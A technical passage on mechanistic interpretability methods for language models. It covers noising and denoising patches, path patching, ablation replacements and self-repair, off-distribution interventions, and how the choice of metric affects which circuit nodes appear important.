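The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond to the patch almost linearly. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines how much the direction of patching matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of noising and by the effect of denoising. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the "John and Mary" sentences, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.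 For the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, denoising and noising each missed heads that belong to the known circuit. Denoising ranked head 9.9, one of the three Name Mover Heads, first out of 144, with an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference. Noising ranked it twelfth, with an effect of only 0.294. Of nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name, noising ranked all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one that high. The corrupted prompt repeats no name, so restoring one of these heads by itself has little effect.

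However, the sign of the interaction doesn't identify the type of gate. It is positive for the heads that detect the repeated name, as in an AND gate, but also for two heads that push the model towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by patching heads in pairs.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show which nodes can be found by patching in each direction when the nodes form a chain. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the information that the previous word was "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

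Noising finds the whole circuit. Corrupting the vector for either word, the head's output or the neuron's output is enough to lose "Prize".

Denoising finds only the neuron. If the researcher restores the head's output, the second position receives the information about "Nobel", but the word there is still random, so the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring the vector for "Peace" also fails, because the information about "Nobel" is missing. The head's output and the word "Peace" form an AND, meaning the neuron needs both. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already includes the results of everything before it.

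A successful denoising patch usually identifies a point where the model already has all the information it needs, but reveals little about the earlier nodes that gathered it. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a point a cross-section of the circuit.

More specific corrupted prompts could recover some of the missing detail. With "Nobel" followed by a random word, or a random word followed by "Peace", the researcher could see which node depends on which word. But noising the vector for "Peace" changes the input to both the head and the neuron, so if the behaviour breaks, the researcher still can't tell which of them uses that vector.

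### Path patching

An ordinary patch to a head affects everything that reads its output, directly or through other nodes. The measured effect therefore combines the head's direct effect on the model's output with its indirect effect through later heads. Path patching can separate the two by letting the patch reach only chosen later nodes.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In the first, node A affects the output only through node B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or partly cancels it. Patching either node changes the output in both structures.

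Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for their study of the "John and Mary" sentences. The procedure needs a sender, which is the head under test, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both.
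2. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Freeze all other heads at their clean values, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that each receiver would take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receivers set to the recorded values and everything after them recomputed, and measure the logit difference.

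Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through a third head. Any change in the receiver must have come straight through the residual stream or through MLPs. Wang and colleagues count both routes as direct, so their "direct effect" is broader than it would be if they had also frozen the MLPs.

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.0 and noising A as usual lowers it to 1.0. The researcher then patches only the path from A to the final residual stream. If the logit difference stays at 3.0, A acts entirely through later heads. If it falls to 1.8, A has a direct effect of 1.2, and the remaining 0.8 depends on later heads. To test whether B is one of them, the researcher repeats the procedure with B's query, key or value input as the receiver. This also shows whether A influences where B attends or what B copies.

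Ordinary patching missed several important heads in the previous section's tests. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* therefore concludes that finding the full circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### A general form for paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, in which each layer adds its result to the stream:

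$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each copy its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four copies are the same, this is the original network. A researcher who believes that the second layer doesn't use the output of the first can test this by replacing $x_3$ with a different input and keeping the other three. If the researcher is right, the output won't change. Patching the node $f_0$ couldn't test this, because it would also change the term $f_0(x_1)$, which goes straight to the output.

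For a larger network, a hypothesis is a list of paths that matter. The researcher gives the original input to those paths and a different input to the rest, then measures how much the output changes on average. In this simple design, each extra layer doubles the number of paths.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a popular explanation of induction heads. These heads help a model continue repeated text, for instance by completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name occurred earlier. According to this explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then finds where the current token occurred before and copies the token that followed it.

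They tested this on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using 100,000 excerpts of ordinary web text. On their scale, 100% means the listed paths reproduce the model's loss on every token, and 0% means the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

| Paths that count as important | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also routes through other first-layer heads that read the same tokens | 48.6% |
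| Also routes from the last few tokens, so that longer phrases can match | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head repeat earlier words without a match | 73.5% |

The standard explanation was a reasonable start but accounted for less than a third of what the two heads contributed. People still had to come up with each refinement themselves, by looking at attention patterns or at the tokens where the current hypothesis failed, and then used the method to test it.

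A high score doesn't guarantee a complete list, either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical nodes. A list containing only a majority of them would explain the behaviour perfectly but leave out the rest, as in the OR problem.

Many researchers patch one link at a time, which changes every path that uses the link. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents IPE, a method that isolates one complete path from the input to the output, and reports that IPE recovers the known circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences.

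### Patching several adjacent layers

If patching single nodes has little effect, a researcher can patch several at once. In sliding-window patching, they restore the MLP outputs of, say, layers 2 to 6 together, record the effect for layer 4, the middle of the window, then move the window up one layer and repeat. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten layers to trace facts in GPT-2 XL.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares these joint effects with the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. If the layers contributed independently, the two would match. In GPT-2 XL, with Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak joint effect was higher than the peak summed effect at all three window sizes.

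| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by peak of summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring windows of layers made it look stronger. Restoring only one layer leaves the next layers adding corrupted information, while a window replaces their outputs too. Several layers may also work together like an AND gate, so that restoring each one separately has no effect but restoring them all has a large one.

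Using probability as the metric may also have contributed, because equal increases in a logit can produce very unequal increases in probability. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum across different metrics and types of corruption.

A peak from a ten-layer window therefore shows that those ten layers together can restore the answer, but it doesn't show that the middle layer is special. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

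Patching components together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. With OR, denoising A and B together restores no more than denoising one of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an extreme case when they noised heads in GPT-2 small using sentences with three unrelated names. Patching the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was corrupted.

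## Ablation and its side effects on the rest of the network

Researchers ablate a node to measure how well a model performs without the information in it. Every ablation replaces the node's activation with another value, so the measured effect depends on that value as well as on the node. Even dropping the node from the sum in the residual stream is equivalent to setting its output to zero, which later layers may never have received from it.

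### Four replacement values

Suppose a head copies names to the last token and its output there is two numbers. The first is 4 whenever the head copies a name. The second is 3 for "Mary" and −3 for "John". Each name is the answer in half of the prompts. In the current prompt $x$ the answer is "Mary", so the head's activation $z(x)$ is (4, 3).

| Ablation | Replacement for $z(x)$ | Head's output in the example |
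|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | (0, 0) |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[z(x')]$, the average over many prompts | (4, 0) |
| Resample | $z(x')$, from one random prompt $x'$ | (4, 3) or (4, −3) |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[L(f(x; a), f(x))]$ | The constant that does the least damage |

In the last row, $f(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $f(x; a)$ is its prediction when the node's activation is $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are.

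Zero ablation removes everything the head writes. Mean ablation removes the information about which name the head carries but keeps the signal that a name is coming, so later nodes that need only that signal can still work. With a hundred names instead of two, the mean would blend them without favouring any. Resampling also keeps the signal that there is a name, but it inserts a particular name, which is sometimes right by chance, so researchers average over several draws.

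The source of the other prompts determines what mean and resample ablation keep. If the prompts came from ordinary text, most would have no name to copy, and the ablation would also remove most of the 4. The noising described in the previous section is similar, but its $x'$ is a corrupted partner of the current prompt instead of a random prompt. Some papers call that resample ablation too.

### Why zero is an arbitrary value

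*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for an activation. In the example, later layers have always received a 4 along with a name, and training may have adjusted them to it. Setting the activation to zero removes the 4, which can disrupt nodes that have nothing to do with choosing between "Mary" and "John".

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two methods while cutting models down to the parts needed for one task. With zero ablation, the reduced model needed more nodes to perform well. According to the paper, this is because zeroing an irrelevant node can disturb later nodes that matter. But Conmy and colleagues' tests on two tiny transformers showed that zero ablation isn't always the worse choice.

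Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a node's value can hurt a model. Deletion removes the information that the node carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that did not occur in training. Only deletion matters to a researcher who wants to know what the node contributes.

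Optimal ablation replaces a node's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which keeps spoofing as low as possible. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement gives the average of the losses from many constants, and that can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Li and Janson find the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the node's mean output.

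They tried each method on every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, one at a time, using the "John and Mary" sentences. The table shows how much damage each method did at the median node, relative to optimal ablation, and how well its ranking of the nodes agreed with the ranking from paired prompts, in which random names replace the original ones.

| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
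|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |
| Paired prompt | 1.1 | 1 |

For the median node, at least eight ninths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation even though every value it inserts comes from a real prompt, probably because a specific wrong name disrupts later layers more than an average of names does. Paired prompts did almost as little damage as optimal ablation, so whether a replacement value fits the rest of the prompt seems to matter more than whether it occurs naturally on some other prompt.

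Li and Janson also used optimal ablation in place of Gaussian noise to trace facts in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's token vectors with a trained constant and restored the attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. The effect was concentrated in fewer layers than with noise. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

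Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. The researcher has to train a constant for every node, and the constant can preserve anything the prompts have in common. If a node writes the same useful signal on every prompt in the dataset, both mean and optimal ablation will leave the signal in place and the node will look unimportant.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Even a well-chosen replacement changes the input to later layers, and those layers can respond in a way that hides the loss, which is called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, Backup Name Mover Heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named self-repair after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

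"The Hydra Effect" studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, the paper calculated how much the attention or MLP output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. It then ablated that output by replacing it with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell. The logit should have fallen by at least the direct contribution, and by more if later layers depended on the ablated one. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less.

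In the example runs, one later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was removed. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it.

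Compensation by later layers can change which nodes a researcher considers important. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when head A is ablated, so the measured drop is 0.6. Head B adds only 0.8, but nothing compensates for its loss, so the measured drop is the full 0.8. Head B now ranks above head A, and a researcher who kept only heads with an effect above 0.7 would discard head A, even though it contributes two and a half times as much as head B.

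Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail, but they didn't test this.

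### How irregular self-repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

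They resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens from its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Self-repair was common among heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens later layers overcompensated, and the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. One head in Pythia-410M often made large direct contributions, but their size didn't clearly correlate with the effect of ablating the head. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by dividing every measured effect by a constant such as 0.3.

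Rushing and Nanda don't think this ruins the search for circuits. The search only has to separate important nodes from unimportant ones, and a few nodes usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after a large reduction. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the remaining 30%. Borderline nodes may still end up on the wrong side of a cutoff, because later layers compensate for some of them and not for others.

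### Normalisation, erasure and backup

Part of the repair comes from arithmetic. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia) divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

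$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output.

The type of ablation affects how often the normalisation scale shrinks. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had already been raising it. On average, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution,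 a figure they treat as rough.

Another part comes from later nodes that normally cancel some of what an earlier node writes. Suppose an early node adds $x$ to a logit and a later node responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a total of $0.3x$. If a researcher ablates the early node, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often do much of it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, the neurons differed between prompts, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

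In anti-erasure, no other node takes over the ablated node's function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation generally works this way. Later nodes already oppose the earlier node in the intact model, and ablating it reduces that opposition. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are the same intervention at different strengths. The paper tests the idea in four instruction-tuned models and on the "John and Mary" circuit.

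*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another and found signs of both release and backup. Suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero, and the net contribution from backup heads rose. The backup heads did not respond in the same way when the experiment blocked only the direct path from the retrieval heads to them, so they must depend on some other change that full ablation causes. The release of opposition may not account for all self-repair.

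Layers often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore also remove much of the next layer's correction. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so effects measured there may be a poor guide to newer models.

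### States that ordinary inputs do not produce

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. The normalisation result made them suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of off-distribution activations, the problem that Zhang and Nanda had suspected with Gaussian noise. Training doesn't teach a model to respond sensibly to such activations. Even replacing an activation with one from a real prompt can put the network in an off-distribution state, because the rest of it is still processing a different prompt.

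*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching can produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and therefore outside the circle. The paper proves that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

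They also measured three interventions in language models. One adds the average difference between two kinds of prompt to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the activation to swap between prompts. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from each other.

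Such a difference can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the next layer's result stays the same. In other cases the patch activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs. They built a three-unit network that chooses class A when the sum of the units is above zero. To turn class B inputs into class A, they added the average difference between the classes.

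| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches give the expected answer. But the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so it is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both as confirmation.

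The same patch may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal too weak to matter on natural inputs pushed the patched input into a third class. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts.

### Distance and interaction effects

Large changes can distort results even without a hidden pathway. The previous section introduced the interaction, the part of a node's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

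$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \kappa.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the node's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the node, and $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of the later computation over the states involved. Moving the corrupted state halfway towards the clean one halves both changes and cuts the limit to a quarter or less.

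They checked this on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the activations had moved. By contrast, it was nearly zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test circuit-finding methods. A method can therefore do well on those models even if it can't handle such interactions.

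### Keeping replacements close to natural states

The simplest remedy is to take replacements from real prompts that closely resemble the current one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer corrupted prompts to zero and mean ablation partly because corrupted prompts tend to keep the model closer to its ordinary states. A mean over real activations may not do this, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces the mean activation Wang and colleagues used. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros, holding the normalisation scale fixed during the ablation, or patching single paths instead of whole nodes. A researcher can also repeat an experiment with another type of ablation. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reruns its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

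For trained interventions, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same meaning. In a test of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They stress that this makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library that checks the distance automatically. The library is for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. It compares each patched activation with a sample of ordinary ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. If a patched activation is far from the sample, the library labels the patch harmless when its effect is small and pernicious when its effect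 is large. This rule is crude, because patching an important node should also have a large effect.

### Testing the detectors with planted pathways

Testing such checks requires knowing which patches succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) made this possible in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. If an intervention produced the expected answer and the answer flipped when Liu and Chen switched the pathways off, they knew the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

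The experiments included about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. In three designs, the pathway drove some neurons outside their normal range. In the fourth, every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

The table shows the range of each detector's scores across models and tasks, counting only interventions that produced the expected answer. A score is the chance that the detector rates a random intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random genuine success, so guessing would give 0.5.

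| Detector | Some neurons outside their normal range | All neurons within their normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after moving later states towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the patched location was often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. The wrong patches could therefore pass a check like the one in *reward-lens*.

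Clamping means rerunning the patched model with the MLP neurons after the patch held within the range they have in natural runs that give the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when individual neurons behaved unusually, but no detector was reliable across all models and tasks when only their combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and no patch that replaced a whole activation did. Interventions tuned by an optimiser, such as DAS, are riskier. When a model had a planted pathway of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task went through that pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already warned that subspace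 patches can mislead in this way.

The low rate in the original models is reassuring for ordinary patching, but it includes only cases the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same test detected at least 80% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unusual. The test also doesn't cover attention heads or any position except the last. Clamping is itself an intervention, so later layers may compensate for it.

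## Measuring an effect and deciding which nodes count

Most examples so far have used the logit difference, but researchers also measure patching effects with log probability, probability, KL divergence and accuracy. The choice of metric can change which nodes seem important. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several, because this takes little computation compared with running the model.

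### Five metrics

In the table, $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ is its probability, $r$ is the right answer and $w$ is the chosen wrong answer.

| Metric | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell_r - \ell_w$ | Changes that raise or lower both answers equally |
| Log probability | $\log p_r = \ell_r - \log \sum_t e^{\ell_t}$ | Further gains once the right answer is almost certain |
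| Probability | $p_r = e^{\ell_r} / \sum_t e^{\ell_t}$ | Large changes in the logits when $p_r$ is near 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t p_t^{\text{clean}} \log (p_t^{\text{clean}} / p_t)$ | Whether a change helped or hurt the right answer |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts where $r$ has the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top token the same |

KL divergence is zero if the patched model gives every token the same probability as in the clean run, and it grows with any difference. You don't have to choose a wrong answer to use it, so it works for any behaviour, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the behaviour.

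Accuracy is the least sensitive of the five. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on simple additions, where its accuracy was 0.0%, and on repeating a four-word sequence, where it was 99.5%. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 on the additions and −0.83 on the sequences, so it could still move in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda don't accept accuracy for exploring, but they do for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

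### Why the logit difference suits a transformer

The logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a node that always lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John", by 1 always adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the rest of the model.

Suppose "Mary" has only one competing token, whose logit stays fixed, and a node adds 1 to the logit of "Mary". This multiplies the odds of "Mary" by $e \approx 2.72$, whatever they were before.

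| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in probability | Gain in log probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 |

The node does the same thing in every row, but probability makes it look about fourteen times as important in the second row as in the first. Log probability measures its effect consistently while the answer is unlikely, then levels off as the answer becomes likely.

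The logit difference is also unaffected by nodes that raise the logits of all names equally. Such nodes make the model more likely to predict a name, but they don't favour "Mary" over "John". Probability and log probability combine both effects.

Probabilities are still useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports them alongside logits because logit scales can differ greatly between models. Probabilities also show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, which the difference between two logits doesn't.

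### When damage looks like recovery

Like the earlier patch that sets every logit to zero, a denoising patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by removing the wrong answer's lead, even if the right answer's logit falls.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately. The problem is smaller when the model gives both answers the same logit on the corrupted prompt, because the wrong answer then has no advantage that patching could remove.

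### How much the metric changes the result

Zhang and Nanda measured the same patches with three metrics. The table shows how many heads passed their cut-off of two standard deviations when they corrupted prompts by swapping tokens. In the docstring task, they counted each head separately at each position.

| Task and corrupted token | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
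| "John and Mary", second "John" | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| "John and Mary", first two names | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Greater-than, start year | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Docstring, missing argument | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The logit difference flagged every head that probability flagged, plus some others. A longer list isn't automatically better, but the extra heads in the second row all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The two docstring heads that all three metrics flagged are the ones that earlier work had found to move the answer to the end of the prompt.

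The metric also affects where in a prompt a model seems to retrieve a fact. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swaps | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

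When the prompt is corrupted with noise, patching the last subject token has a larger effect than patching the middle subject tokens if the effect is measured by probability, but a smaller one if it is measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability when they concluded that the model retrieves facts at the last subject token. That token still has a substantial effect on the logit difference, so the result doesn't refute their conclusion, but retrieval looks less concentrated there.

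Measuring relative changes in probability can exaggerate a peak even more. For arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work that divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. A gain of 0.02 counts as 20 if the corrupted probability is 0.001, but only as 0.2 if it is 0.1. With token swaps, the corrupted probability was usually tiny, and this metric gave an extremely sharp peak.

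Metrics sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a measure of how closely an internal vector matched a target. Heimersheim and Nanda treat such agreement as stronger evidence than any single metric. When metrics conflict, they trust the logit difference most.

### Nodes that push against the right answer

Some nodes consistently lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10, for the "John and Mary" sentences and called them Negative Name Mover Heads. Corrupting either head's direct path to the output raises the logit difference.

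*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model might have a head like 10.7. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, where the head improves the model's predictions overall. In the "John and Mary" sentences, the repeated word that the head suppresses is the right answer. Whether a node counts as negative therefore depends on the prompts and the metric.

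Probability can miss negative nodes because it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Patching a head changed this by an average of 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across heads, so a head had to lower it by more than 0.027 to count as negative. Restoring head 11.10 missed this cut-off because it lowered the probability by 0.022, even though that was almost three quarters of the total. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference.

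When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both negative heads. Measuring the logit difference again revealed them. With Gaussian noise on the second "John", the probability was 0.13, which was high enough to detect both heads. KL divergence can also miss both, as it did when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names.

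Negative nodes also make it hard to judge whether a circuit is complete. Suppose the helpful nodes add 6 to the logit difference and the negative nodes subtract 3, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and no negative nodes also scores 3, even though it leaves out much of the computation.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because it penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as too weak. For the "John and Mary" task, their ACDC algorithm matched the published circuit much more closely with KL divergence (a score of 0.869, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) than with the logit difference (0.589). But even with KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads only at very low cut-offs. Another search method they tested did better on this task with the logit difference, so the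 best metric also depends on the search method.

A researcher who ranks nodes or edges by their effects also has to decide how to treat negative effects. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ignore the sign when they select edges. They point out that keeping only the highest positive scores would produce a better-performing circuit but omit nodes that matter because they hurt performance.

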